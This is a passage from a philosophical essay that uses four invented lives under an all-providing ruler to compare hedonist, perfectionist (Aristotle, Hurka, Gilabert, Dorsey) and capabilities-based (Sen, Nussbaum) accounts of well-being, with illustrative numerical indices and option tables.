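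How much this matters depends on whether a judge's preference makes a life better or is only evidence that it is better. Hauskeller compares Mill's test to choosing a car by finding out what the local dealer drives. This may be a good method, but the dealer's preference doesn't make the car good. If he knows his business, he drives it because it is good. On Crisp's reading, too, Mill's judges detect that one pleasure is better, much as they detect that one is more intense, and they can be mistaken. D's life could then still be better after the last judge had died, although it would be harder for anyone to know. If the preferences themselves made it better, it would have to be better because of what past judges preferred, or because of what a judge would prefer if there were one.

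Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, holds that people test conceptions of the good by living according to them. If she is right, a population in which everyone lived like A would have stopped running these experiments. Its members could sincerely report that they were content, but they would learn nothing from their contentment about how C or D might have fared.

### Whether the test still measures pleasure

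Henry Sidgwick, T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley and G. E. Moore all argued, in different versions, that Mill gave up hedonism when he distinguished higher from lower pleasures. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, then one pleasure can be better than another only by being more pleasant, and a difference in quality is really a difference in quantity. If a higher pleasure is better for some other reason, such as its nobility, then something besides pleasure is good. Moore used the analogy of someone who thinks that colour is the only good thing. That person has no reason to prefer red to blue, unless red is somehow more of a colour.

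Green's objection focused on dignity. David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, explains it using Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates considers the suggestion that piety is whatever all the gods love. If the gods have good reasons for loving something as pious, it must already be pious before they love it. Similarly, if judges prefer an active life because they sense its dignity, that life must already have a value that their preference and pleasure don't explain.

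Crisp thinks the dilemma begs the question, because it assumes that only intensity and duration can affect how valuable a pleasure is. Mill can say that the nature of the experience matters too. An experience isn't good just because it is intellectual, or just because it lasts four minutes, but both properties can affect how valuable the enjoyment is. If someone asks why intellectual enjoyment is more valuable, Mill has to answer that it just is, but Bentham has to say the same about intense enjoyment.

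The defence is consistent, but Crisp admits that it leaves a gap. If nobility can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, it is hard to see why it adds nothing to an experience that nobody enjoys. Mill simply refuses to allow that it could. Hauskeller, who sides with Green, Bradley and Moore, complains that "quality" is a placeholder for whatever makes the higher pleasures better, and that Mill never identifies what that is.

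Hedonists who accept differences in quality also disagree about how large they are. Riley (2008), in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?*, takes them to be infinite, so no amount of a lower pleasure could match a higher one. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, holds that quality and quantity trade off against each other, as they do with wine. If so, C needs only a modest advantage in quality to be better off than A or B. Suppose that half of C's 8 points come from demanding activity, that each of those 4 points is worth *w* ordinary points, and that all of B's 9 points are ordinary. C is then better off than B if 4 + 4*w* is greater than 9, so *w* must be above 1.25. The same figure applies to A, who also scores 9. Riley's view requires no such calculation to compare A with C, but B is harder to place because he gets a small amount of higher pleasure from his two hours.

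Yonehara (2014) interprets Mill without relying on either quality or quantity. On this reading, giving up a higher pleasure for a lower one brings the particular pain of recognizing that one's life is degenerate. This keeps dignity within hedonism, but it gives C no advantage over A. B's score already includes any such pain, and A doesn't feel it because she doesn't know that her life might be degenerate.

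### How far the test takes a welfarist

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brink concludes that Mill was a perfectionist about happiness. He points out that "pleasure" can mean either a feeling or an activity, as when someone says that surfing is her greatest pleasure. He argues that Mill's higher pleasures are mainly activities, that happiness consists in exercising the higher capacities, and that the judges' preferences are evidence of this. Clark (2010) also reads Mill as a perfectionist in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, based on the failures of development that Mill records in his *Autobiography*. A review of Brink's *Mill's Progressive Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the rival reading, that developing one's potential is desirable because it gives access to more desirable kinds of pleasure.

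The same life usually comes out better on both readings, but not if the ruler could, like Nozick's machine, give B the feeling that C gets from playing a difficult sonata. B would then have everything that made C's life better on the hedonistic reading, but none of it on Brink's. If C played just as well but had stopped enjoying it, the playing would no longer do C any good on the hedonistic reading, but it might still do so on Brink's.

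Someone who cares only about good experience can therefore accept much of Mill's view. She can rank C above A and B despite C's lower score, provided that C enjoys the activity and that enjoyment of that kind is worth enough. She can also say that A has missed something, even though A will never notice. But on her view, B's extra skill gives him no advantage over A unless he enjoys having or using it.

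Mill's distinction between kinds of pleasure does not favour D over C either, since both use their faculties and C uses them for longer, unless useful work gives a pleasure that nothing else can. Mill believed it does. He expected human effort to conquer most poverty and disease, and he thought that anyone who took even a small part in the struggle would find "a noble enjoyment" in it that they would not give up for any selfish indulgence. People living under the ruler cannot take part, because the struggle is over.

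To get from here to perfectionism, a welfarist would have to give up the claim that activity benefits people only when they enjoy it. Crisp noted that this was the only claim Mill needed to drop to move beyond hedonism. Crisp rejected it himself in 1997, nine years before he asked for hedonism to be taken more seriously. He imagined a committee of friends and relatives offering to run a 22-year-old's life, choosing the job, the home and the hobbies. The committee has a good record of making decisions, unlike the young person, whose record is poor. Crisp thought accepting would still be a mistake, because running one's own life is part of what makes life worth living.

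## Whether developing and using faculties is good in itself

Perfectionists think that C's thirty hours a week of demanding activity are good even if C takes no pleasure in them, and that A's life lacks something that more satisfaction cannot make up for. Brink counts Mill as a perfectionist. The classic argument for this view is Aristotle's.

### Aristotle and the person who sleeps through life

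In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what happiness is, meaning the best life for a human being. He says the good of a flute player or a sculptor lies in doing that work well. Carpenters and tanners have a function, or characteristic work, and so do eyes, hands and feet. Aristotle thinks a human being must have one too. He rules out taking in food and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves a life of activity guided by reason. A good lyre player does what any lyre player does, only well, so the human good is rational activity done well. It also requires a complete life, because one good day isn't enough to make a person happy.

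The argument has two weak steps. Eyes and hands have functions because they serve a larger body, and it isn't clear what human beings serve. A creature can also perform its function well and still have a miserable life, as a superb guard dog might.

Aristotle also argues that happiness lies in exercising virtue, by which he means any excellence of character or intellect, and not just in having it. A person could have virtues and sleep through his whole life, and Aristotle thinks nobody would call him happy except to defend a theory at all costs. He compares this to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to people who compete, even if someone stronger is watching. B resembles the sleeper, except that he uses his faculties for two hours a week. If Aristotle is right, a ruler that gave everyone an excellent education but left them nothing to do with it would have provided very little of what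 makes a life good.

### Hurka's theory

The most detailed modern version of the view that developing and using human faculties is good in itself is Thomas Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993). Von Kriegstein's *Perfection and Success* follows the philosopher Dale Dorsey in dividing such theories into three parts: the principle that it is good for people to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature, an account of which capacities are central, and an account of what it takes to develop and exercise them.

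Hurka defines human nature as the properties that nothing could be human without and that humans have as living things. The second condition excludes properties that a stone also has, such as being identical to itself. This leaves certain physical capacities, the theoretical rationality people use to form beliefs, and the practical rationality they use to form aims and carry them out. Hurka gives physical perfection less value than either kind of rationality and treats the two kinds as roughly equal.

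For Hurka, exercising theoretical rationality to a high degree means having many true, justified beliefs that are connected in complex ways. He judges the quality of beliefs and aims by their form, not by whether their subject is noble. They are better if they cover more space, time and objects, and if they fit into a hierarchy, as when one law explains many facts or one long project gives a point to hundreds of small tasks. Someone who understands the laws of planetary motion therefore does better than someone who has memorized a telephone directory. Playing complex and difficult games also rates highly by this standard.

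This measure could favour D over C, hour for hour. An engineer who keeps a city's water clean has an aim that covers many people and many years, and under the ruler nobody needs to have that aim. There are more aims of this size in D's world. D's advantage isn't guaranteed, because C could still master cosmology or spend a decade building a cathedral.

Hurka also needs a way to add up perfection. He favours balance within a life, so an extra unit of one perfection counts for more when a person has less of it relative to the others. This seems to reward doing a little of everything, but Hurka replies that, in practice, people usually do best by specializing moderately.

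The two simplest ways to combine value across years and across people are to add it up or to average it, and both have implausible results. If we add, a long enough life with hardly any development is better than a short and brilliant one, and a vast population of people slightly more active than A is better than a smaller population of accomplished people. If we average, adding a very good life to a population of excellent ones makes things worse. Hurka takes a view between these, on which each additional year or life adds something, but less than the one before.

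### Human nature or a list of goods

Some perfectionists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life excellent, but don't derive these goods from a theory of human nature. Hurka (2021), in the encyclopedia entry *Perfectionism*, calls these theories perfectionist in the broad sense and reserves the narrow sense for theories that ground the goods in human nature.

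A's life contains almost nothing of value under a theory that counts only the development of rational capacities. It contains more under a list that includes friendship and aesthetic experience, because she may have close friends and love the sea she swims in.

How much activity is enough also depends on what perfection means. If it means developing human nature, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone with extraordinary potential who stops at a modest level has not achieved it. On a list theory, a successful life plausibly requires only a certain amount of each good. B might reach that amount by playing string quartets for two hours a week, and C's other twenty-eight hours would then be optional.

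Hurka later stopped trying to explain every item on the list by human nature. By 2001 he was treating pleasure as a separate good that perfectionism doesn't account for. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book *The Best Things in Life* lists the goods as pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, argues that a theory should unify its values where it can, but shouldn't ignore values that seem compelling in order to do so.

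### A crude index for the four lives

A simple way to score the exercise of faculties is to multiply a person's skill by their weekly hours of demanding activity. The table compares this score with two other formulas.

| Life (invented) | Skill | Hours | Skill × hours | Skill × square root of hours | Skill + hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 16 | 11.3 | 10 |
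| C | 8 | 30 | 240 | 43.8 | 38 |
| D | 8 | 25 | 200 | 40 | 33 |

C comes first on all three formulas, followed by D, B and A. Any formula that rises with both skill and hours gives the same order, because C, D and B have equal skill and differ only in hours, and A has the least of both. The size of the gaps means much less because it depends on the formula. C's score is fifteen times B's on the first formula and less than four times B's on the other two.

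The index omits quality, balance and rest, and correcting for them could erase C's small lead over D. The two would tie if an hour of D's work were worth 1.2 hours of C's, or if hours beyond twenty-five a week added nothing because people need rest. If C spent all thirty hours on chess while D's work called for judgement, dexterity and tact, Hurka's preference for balance would favour D. Each of B's two hours would have to be worth fifteen of C's for B to tie with C, which might be true of a great mathematician but hardly of most people. So the index supports ranking C and D above B, and B above A, but it doesn't show whether C or D comes first.

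The formulas also give Aristotle's sleeper different scores. A person with 8 points of skill who spends no hours using it scores 0 if we multiply the two numbers, because unused skill then counts for nothing. Adding them gives 8, because skill then counts even when it is unused.

When we add the scores of different people, fifteen people like B equal one like C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of perfectionism that would favour C over the fifteen, because they give each further unit of perfection more weight the more a person already has. In the most extreme version, associated with Nietzsche, only the greatest people count. A ruler that accepted this version would not object to millions of people living like A, so long as a few lived like Goethe.

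### What B lacks and what A lacks

B lacks only the exercise of his faculties, which he can begin tomorrow. How bad this is depends on whether we judge his present week or his whole life. In *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2016) discusses Angela, a retired diplomat who enjoys creature comforts and no longer uses the capacities her work required. She seems to fare at least as well in retirement as before, which looks like a counterexample to perfectionism. Antti Kauppinen replies that past exercise counts as well as present exercise. On one version of his proposal, a life goes better when each capacity is central to it at some point, so a working life followed by years of sociable leisure may be better than work to the end. If B is a surgeon who retired when the ruler arrived, he may have little to regret, but if he trained for ten years and never operated, the only past exercise he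 has is his training.

A has neither developed the ability nor used it, and she couldn't change this just by deciding to. Unlike the guide who forgot the hills, she never had the ability. But perfectionists judge her life by what she could have become, so they would find it lacking even if everyone she knows lives the same way.

### Trivial capacities, cruel ones and the charge of circularity

If developing human nature is good, every part of it should be worth developing, but some parts clearly aren't. Bernard Williams pointed out that humans light fires and, unlike many other animals, have sex without regard to season. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, adds that humans may be the only creatures that can deliberately torment one another psychologically. If perfectionism means cultivating whatever is unique to humans, it includes cruelty and excludes pleasure, which other animals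 also feel. If it means cultivating whatever is essential to humans, it includes even the capacity to block the sun from someone else's view.

The theory looks circular if its defenders give the obvious reply that only capacities worth having count. An activity would then be good because it exercises a central capacity, and the capacity would be central because exercising it is good.

Gilabert thinks the reasoning only appears circular. Judgements about good lives can be *evidence* for which capacities matter, while the capacities *explain* why those lives are good. A doctor reasons similarly when she infers an infection from a fever and then explains the fever by the infection. Gilabert also distinguishes the claim that a capacity is valuable from the further claim that a person should use it in a particular way, for instance by becoming a judge or a political activist. The further claim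 develops the first rather than repeating it.

This answers the charge of circularity, but it weakens a common argument for perfectionism. Bradford has argued that perfectionism is superior because it gives a unified explanation of why knowledge, achievement and other goods belong on the list. Von Kriegstein objects that if perfectionists adjust their account of human nature until it yields a plausible list, its fit with that list is no evidence for the theory. Dorsey had earlier made the stronger claim that no discovery about human nature would make us revise our judgements about well-being. If he is right, learning that reason is part of the human essence will not persuade anyone who doubts that A's life is lacking.

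### Card-throwing, bad luck and the deep problem

Even a carefully chosen set of capacities may not explain everything that is good for a person. Dorsey (2024), in *Prudential Perfectionism*, borrows an example from P. G. Wodehouse in which Bertie Wooster hides from his aunt's telegrams at his club and spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon is good for Bertie, though he exercises no capacity that perfectionists usually prize. Bradford replies that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain are also part of human nature. Dorsey answers that this readmits the trivial capacities. If we count whatever is characteristic of humans, someone who wants sex only in winter is worse off for not exercising the human capacity for sex in every season.

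Von Kriegstein argues that perfectionism doesn't explain even the examples perfectionists favour. A surgeon who operates brilliantly but loses the patient through bad luck has used her faculties as fully as one whose patient survives. Someone who reasons perfectly from misleading evidence has exercised theoretical rationality but ends up with a false belief. Most people think success adds value in both cases. Von Kriegstein advises perfectionists to accept that it doesn't, and to say that brilliant failure contains what makes achievement valuable. He admits that this is highly counterintuitive. The index also ignores success, since it gives D the same 200 points whether the patients live or die.

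Bradford asks why developing the human essence is valuable at all, which she calls the *deep problem*. She answers that every theory of well-being rests on something it can't explain, and that a hedonist also can't say why pleasure is good. In that respect, perfectionism is no worse off than hedonism. But a person in pain rarely needs an argument that relief would be good for her, whereas A might sincerely ask what geometry would do for her. Perfectionists can say that A is in no position to judge, but then, like Mill, they are relying on the judgement of people who have developed their faculties.

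Dorsey's own solution is to base a person's good on her being a valuer, rather than on her species. He finds it arbitrary to use species. If Neanderthals had survived and now shared our towns, friendships and conversations, it would be absurd to think that their good was fundamentally different from ours. On his view, people flourish when they value things coherently and appropriately and the things they value come about.

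On this version of perfectionism, whether people lose anything under the ruler depends on what they value. Dorsey imagines that he wants to hear a movement of a Beethoven symphony and is indifferent between going to a concert and having his spouse put on the record. He thinks he flourishes equally either way. Similarly, if A coherently and appropriately values good meals, company and the sea, and doesn't care who provides them, she may flourish as much as C. But if C wants to play the symphony, hearing a recording doesn't satisfy that desire.

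### Kitcher's objection and Gilabert's revision

Philip Kitcher (1999), in *Essence and Perfection*, objects on moral grounds that Hurka's theory seems to imply that some people aren't human, because they lack physical capacities or forms of rationality that Hurka treats as essential. Hurka had already suggested in his 1993 book that we can recognize further norms for responding to such "almost-human" individuals, because of what they share with others. Gilabert says that this label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth" and thinks perfectionists can do without it.

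Gilabert's revision drops human nature altogether. A capacity matters because it is valuable and a particular person has it. His candidates include self-determination, theoretical knowledge, empathy, social cooperation and sentience, though nobody needs to have them all. On his account, a person's life goes well, at least in part, when she develops and exercises her valuable capacities on some suitable overall schedule. He connects this with dignity, the standing people have because of those capacities, which calls for a response from others. Even a slave has dignity in this sense, though he is denied the treatment it calls for.

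This lets Gilabert distinguish two people who spend their days in the same way: A, who could have learned to deliberate and make plans but never did, and someone with a severe cognitive disability who could not have learned. He can say that A's life is missing something while judging the other person's life by how well it fulfils the capacities she has. Some unwelcome comparisons remain, though, because he suggests that people might have reason to give themselves capacities they lack, such as a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar. If gaining a capacity can make someone better off, people who can't gain it seem to be missing a benefit too.

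Some of Gilabert's criticisms of work under capitalism also apply to C. He objects to work in which people have no control over production, don't develop their talents, or don't aim to meet the needs of others. C develops plenty of talent, but has no say in how the ruler produces things and contributes nothing that anybody needs. If making a useful contribution is itself a valuable capacity, as Gilabert suggests, then D exercises a valuable capacity that C can't, and the index leaves it out because it counts only skill and hours.

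A problem with the revision is that nearly any life exercises some capacity. A exercises sentience whenever she enjoys a meal, and empathy whenever she comforts a friend. Gilabert anticipates this worry and replies that, under the theory, worthless capacities still don't count and the suitability of the whole schedule still matters. He also thinks that gains in self-determination often matter more than gains in pleasure, which would put C ahead of A. But that ranking depends on a judgement about the relative importance of different capacities, and someone who gave more weight to sentience and companionship could reach a different verdict.

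### From less excellent to worse off

Even if A's life is less excellent than C's, it doesn't follow that A is worse off. A welfarist can agree that C is the finer example of a human being, just as the guard dog may be the finest in the country, and still ask what good this does C.

According to von Kriegstein, Hurka has repeatedly argued against using the notions of well-being and of what is good *for* someone. On Hurka's theory, a life with less developed faculties contains less of what is good, and everyone has a reason to want more of it, but that is not a claim about the person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the goal is simply the development of human nature, it is unclear why a person's own development should have special importance to her.

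Other perfectionists make the claim about A's interests, and a variation on B's case gives them some support. Suppose B takes a drug that painlessly reduces his skill from 8 to 1, leaves his satisfaction at 9, and erases his memory of what he could do. Many people would say that this is bad for B, without thinking about how admirable he was. A welfarist can reply that B probably didn't want to lose his skill, so a desire theory already counts the harm. If we then suppose that B never cared about his skill, the reaction weakens but may not disappear, and a reader who still has it has some reason to think that capacities matter to well-being.

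The same reader may feel less sure about A, who has the same skill and satisfaction as B has after the drug, but had nothing taken from her. If we pity B and not A, we are probably responding to the loss of a capacity rather than its absence, and the perfectionist standard does not explain why we would treat them differently. A perfectionist would say we should pity A too, because she was denied the chance to develop what B lost.

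### How much weight the loss has against comfort and suffering

Perfectionists disagree widely about this. Some, including Robert Adams and Richard Kraut, have held that pleasure as such has no value, so A's two hundred pleasant afternoons a year have no value in themselves. Derek Parfit considered the claim that a change is for the worse if it deprives us of one of the best things in life, even when it greatly benefits the people it affects. By that claim, a ruler that made everyone comfortable but ended great music would have made the world worse. Parfit saw that the claim is hard to defend if it gives the best things infinite weight, because the best experience isn't infinitely better than one that is slightly less good.

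Gilabert describes three versions of his theory, from strongest to weakest, without choosing between them. The exercise of valuable capacities might be the only basic ingredient of well-being, with pleasure counted as the exercise of sentience. It might be one of several ingredients but take priority over the others, so that pleasure gained by curtailing self-determination wouldn't count as a benefit. Or it might be an important ingredient that enough pleasure can outweigh.

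If perfection and satisfaction can outweigh each other, the four lives show roughly how much a perfectionist must value perfection to prefer C or D to A. Let 100 points on the index be worth *k* points of satisfaction. Then C has a better life than A if 8 + 2.4*k* > 9, so *k* must be above about 0.42. D has a better life than A if 6 + 2*k* > 9, so *k* must be above 1.5. These figures depend on an index whose gaps mean little. But on any reasonable formula, preferring D to A takes a stronger commitment to perfection than preferring C to A, because D gives up three points of satisfaction and C gives up only one. Someone who cares moderately about the exercise of faculties could therefore welcome the ruler and hope that people live like C.

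None of the four lives contains severe suffering, but D is useful only because other people have needs, and a surgeon is useful only if people are ill. Gilabert holds that relieving pain matters more for someone in agony than for someone already comfortable. A perfectionist who agrees could want the ruler to cure every disease, even if that left surgeons as idle as B. The same perfectionist could still object if the ruler took decisions away from comfortable people to make them slightly more comfortable.

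## Comparing what people are able to do: Sen and Nussbaum

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum compare lives mainly by what people are really able to do and be. On their *capabilities approach*, adults decide for themselves which of these opportunities to take. So if B plays the cello well but would rather swim, Sen and Nussbaum don't have to tell him that he is wasting his time, as perfectionists do.

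### From a bicycle to a set of options

Sen developed the approach partly because he thought economists were wrong to measure how well people live by what they own. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) compares two poor people. One has more money and eats more, but has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease, and ends up worse nourished than the other. Sen thinks the richer one clearly doesn't have the higher standard of living, because food is only a means to being nourished.

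Sen calls anything a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, a *functioning*. How much functioning people get out of a resource depends on *conversion factors*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates with a bicycle. A bicycle makes a woman more mobile only if she is fit enough to ride and has learned how (personal factors), if her society lets women cycle (a social factor), and if there are decent roads (an environmental factor). If all these conditions hold, she has the *capability* to get around by bicycle, whether or not she ever does. Her *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings she could choose. Combinations matter because a poor single parent may be able to either hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both.

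Under the ruler, A lacks neither resources nor roads. She could have a cello, a concert hall and all the free time she wants and still be unable to play a sonata, because she lacks the skill, which is a personal conversion factor. But many functionings take no skill. A can eat well, live long and travel wherever she likes, and Sen counts these opportunities as capabilities even if they depend heavily on outside help. If we list only functionings of this kind, A's capability set is larger than D's. It looks small only when we add things that people must do for themselves, such as finding the way across the hills rather than just getting across them. So we can't use the approach to show that A is missing anything until someone has decided which functionings to count.

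### Fasting, starving and resting

Two people can have the same functioning without being equally well off. Sen imagines a very poor woman who has no alternative to starving and a religious man, equally undernourished, who has chosen to fast. He suggests including this difference in the description of what they are doing, since fasting means going without food when one could eat. He calls a functioning described this way a *refined* functioning.

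On an ordinary afternoon, A and B may both be lying on the beach, but B is taking time off from things he could be doing, and A has little to take time off from. The comparison with starving is limited, though. The poor woman presumably wants to eat, and hunger is most of what makes her situation terrible, whereas A may have exactly the life she would choose.

Sen also discusses a man who loses only options he would have turned down. The man picks one of four styles of life and then finds that the other three are no longer available. As Sen explains in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), standard economic theory counts him as no worse off because it values a range of options by the one chosen. Sen replies that choosing may itself be an important functioning. He might read *The Times* when he can buy any newspaper, but if the government insisted on *The Times*, he might prefer another paper, or none.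 Part of this reaction may be resentment of the government, which wouldn't carry over to A, since nobody has forbidden her to play music. Sen concludes only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss in the case of the four styles of life.

### Beneficiaries and agents

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen distinguishes two perspectives on a person and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. From the well-being perspective, a person is a beneficiary with interests that others should consider. From the agency perspective, she is "a doer and a judge", whose aims may have nothing to do with her own welfare. People sometimes fast for a cause, for example, at the expense of their own good. Each perspective has its own kind of achievement and its own kind of freedom.

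Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, applies the distinction to Mohandas Gandhi's 1932 fast against untouchability. Gandhi was free to eat, but he was poorly nourished, and in that respect his well-being was low. He did better as an agent, because he put a moral concern ahead of his own welfare and achieved, among other things, a short-term rapprochement with his political rival B. R. Ambedkar.

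The ruler treats people mainly as beneficiaries. C has far more freedom than D to be healthy and comfortable, but less to do as an agent. Sen says someone acts from *commitment* when she does something that brings her no net benefit, such as helping another person. D does this by giving up a free weekend for a patient. C can't give up comfort to feed the hungry, because nobody is hungry. C can still have aims beyond personal welfare, such as saving a dying language, but the ruler might have saved the language anyway. C's aims could then be fulfilled without C being the one who fulfils them. G. A. Cohen criticized Sen for using the word "freedom" for benefits that people don't control.

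Nussbaum finds the distinction between well-being and agency obscure and calls it a "vestige of utilitarianism". Wells replies that Sen meant the two as overlapping ways of looking at a case, not as precise concepts. Nussbaum can do without the distinction because her list of capabilities already includes planning one's own life.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen has refused to draw up a fixed list. He wants communities to work out through public reasoning which functionings their members have reason to value. This procedure might not help A under the ruler, because a community of people like her would have little practice in reasoning about how to live.

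Nussbaum does offer a list, and she wants every country to put it in its constitution. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She gives practical reason and affiliation a special place because she thinks they organize the others and are part of each one. For example, she doesn't think it is enough for adults to be well nourished if they have no part in planning their own health and nutrition, because that is how we look after infants. A's excellent health doesn't meet this standard, since she has never had to think about it.

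Nussbaum holds that a government has to bring every citizen up to a threshold of each capability, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. The ruler therefore can't offset A's undeveloped practical reason by giving her a longer life. Nussbaum leaves open what justice requires above the threshold. Ratti and Graves (2025) note in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that the height of the threshold is also unclear. If we put it at 4 on the ten-point scale for skill, A falls short with 1 point, while B and C clear it with 8. Someone with 5 points would have no claim under the theory to be raised to 8.

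Nussbaum also distinguishes three kinds of capability. *Basic* capabilities are innate powers that others may or may not nurture, such as a newborn's capacity for language. *Internal* capabilities are trained or developed abilities. *Combined* capabilities are the opportunities people have when their abilities meet suitable political, social and economic conditions. A has the basic capability to make music but not the internal one. A trained cellist in a country that bans music has the internal capability but not the combined one. Repealing the ban would restore the cellist's opportunity at once, whereas A would need years of lessons.

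B and C have the combined capability to make music, but they may lack the combined capability to take part effectively in politics. If the ruler can ignore them, they don't have control over their environment, however good their political judgement is. On a strict reading of Nussbaum's list, they would then fall below one of the ten thresholds, and being able to make music would not make up for it.

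### Four option sets

The table gives each person a short, invented list of ways to live. "Ease" means good meals, company and the sea. D can't choose ease because D has to earn a living.

| Life (invented) | Ways of living open to the person | Way chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ease | Ease |
| B | Ease, music, mathematics, boatbuilding | Ease |
| C | Ease, music, mathematics, boatbuilding | Music |
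| D | Music, boatbuilding, surgery that patients need | Surgery |

B can do everything A can do and three other things. If those three are worth anything, B has the greater capability, even if we don't know how much they are worth. Sen calls this reasoning *dominance*. One life ranks above another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else.

B and C have the same options, so comparing their sets can't favour either of them, whereas perfectionists rank C above B. Dominance doesn't rank C and D either, because each has an option the other lacks. C can choose ease, and D can do surgery that patients need. Sen is content to leave some pairs unranked, writing that "there is no great failure in the inability to babble", but we could rank C and D by deciding roughly how much each option matters.

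The case against A's life is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how we value a set of options. Suppose one judge scores each option by the satisfaction it brings, giving 9 to ease, 8 to music, and 7 each to mathematics and boatbuilding. A perfectionist judge gives ease only 4 and scores the rest the same. In the last row, each option a person turns down adds half a point for the value of having had a choice.

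| How we value a person's options | Satisfaction judge: A, B, C | Perfectionist judge: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen | 9, 9, 8 | 4, 4, 8 |
| The best option | 9, 9, 9 | 4, 8, 8 |
| The number of options | 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4 |
| The option chosen, plus 0.5 for each option declined | 9, 10.5, 9.5 | 4, 5.5, 9.5 |

If ease is the best way to live and a set is worth only as much as its best option, A has lost nothing. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must believe either that one of the options she lacks is better than ease or that having alternatives is good in itself. A welfarist will deny the first claim. The second is harder to dismiss, but it would seem odd for it to justify ten years of cello lessons for someone certain never to play again.

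Counting options gives a clear result for the wrong reason, because A would overtake B if the ruler offered her five kinds of deckchair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a trivial choice, between two equally good brands of washing liquid. Sen holds that the extent of freedom depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as their number.

The last row is closest to Sen's own view, since he gives special importance to the life actually chosen and some value to the other lives available. It is also the only row in which the satisfaction judge ranks B first. B has the most pleasant life and could have lived otherwise, so someone who cares about enjoyment and freedom but not about achievement may well think his life is the best of the three.

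### Why adults get to choose

Sen and Nussbaum have a reason for not ranking C above B. If a government aimed at functionings, it would have to favour one account of how to live, and it might have to feed the man who is fasting. Aiming at capabilities lets people use the same opportunities in different ways. Some philosophers add that people are responsible for what they do with a real opportunity once they have had it. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who can't choose for themselves, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. For them, the aim has to be functionings such as being nourished and healthy.

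Both arguments assume that the opportunity is real. The right to vote is worth little to someone who lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. B's opportunity to play could also be unreal, even though nobody stops him, if his upbringing taught him that only eccentrics bother. The encyclopedia would call this a social conversion factor. Ratti and Graves observe that AI tools shape people's sense of what they could achieve by making some things visible and obscuring others. So a ruler that discouraged music without forbidding it could be restricting B's capabilities as well as shaping his wants.

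### How B turns into A

Even if B's options are real today, he may not keep them. If he gives up his two hours a week of demanding activity and unused skill fades by 10% a year, he has 8 × 0.9ⁿ points of skill left after *n* years. After seven years that is 3.8, just below the threshold of 4 assumed above. After twenty years it is 0.97, about 12% of what he started with and slightly less than A's 1 point. His set then contains only ease, as A's does. The 10% rate is invented, and real skills fade at different speeds.

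If people are responsible for what they do with their opportunities, B has no complaint. But he never decided to give up music. Each day he decided to swim, which reduced his skill by about 0.03%, and after about 7,300 such days he could no longer choose music. His older self has only one option because of choices his younger self made.

It would also be hard for anyone else to notice the change. Sen treats life expectancy as a good indicator of the capability to live long, because nearly everyone who can live longer does. But if hardly anyone plays music, we can't infer in the same way who is able to. B looks the same in his first idle year and his twentieth, and only a test would show the difference.

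So anyone who cares about the options people have over a whole life has a reason to want B to practise, even if practising has no value in itself. To see how much practice he needs, suppose that each weekly hour restores 0.2 points of skill a year. If B keeps up his two hours, they restore 0.4 points a year, and his skill gradually falls to 4, where the 10% loss is also 0.4. To stay at 8, he has to restore 0.8 points a year, which takes four hours a week, twice what he does now but far less than C's thirty.

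Some options also depend on whether other people keep up their skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate about *collective capabilities*, such as friendship and assembly, which nobody can have alone. Playing in a string quartet is another example. In a village of three hundred where one person in a hundred still plays, C can find only two others, one too few for a quartet. B's decision to stop playing therefore also affects other people. The ruler could supply a machine to play the missing part, but whether this restores C's option depends on whether C wanted to hear a quartet or to play with friends.

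The same reasoning applies to less powerful AI systems. Ratti and Graves propose judging AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's central capabilities, paying particular attention to conversion factors. In education, for instance, these tools can give people lessons that were not available where they live. Because Ratti and Graves count trained abilities among the personal conversion factors, their method can also detect a loss of skill. A navigation tool that gets people where they are going but leaves them unable to read a map expands one capability and damages another, and an evaluation that checked only whether users arrived would miss the damage.

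### The case for counting functionings

A population of people like B would practise for exactly four hours a week and spend the rest of their time at ease. They would keep all their options and take hardly any of them. If only capabilities count, this population is doing as well as one made up of people like C, in which orchestras perform and mathematicians prove theorems. Many people will think a theory with that implication is flawed, much as they would doubt the value of a library that nobody visited.

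Several philosophers think capabilities are not enough. Marc Fleurbaey has argued that we should assess refined functionings, which combine what people do with what they could have done, and Anne Phillips has argued for equality of outcomes rather than of opportunities. Under Fleurbaey's proposal, B's chosen ease ranks above A's if having a choice is worth anything. C doesn't automatically rank above B, since both choose freely. To rank them, we would first have to decide whether music is better than ease.

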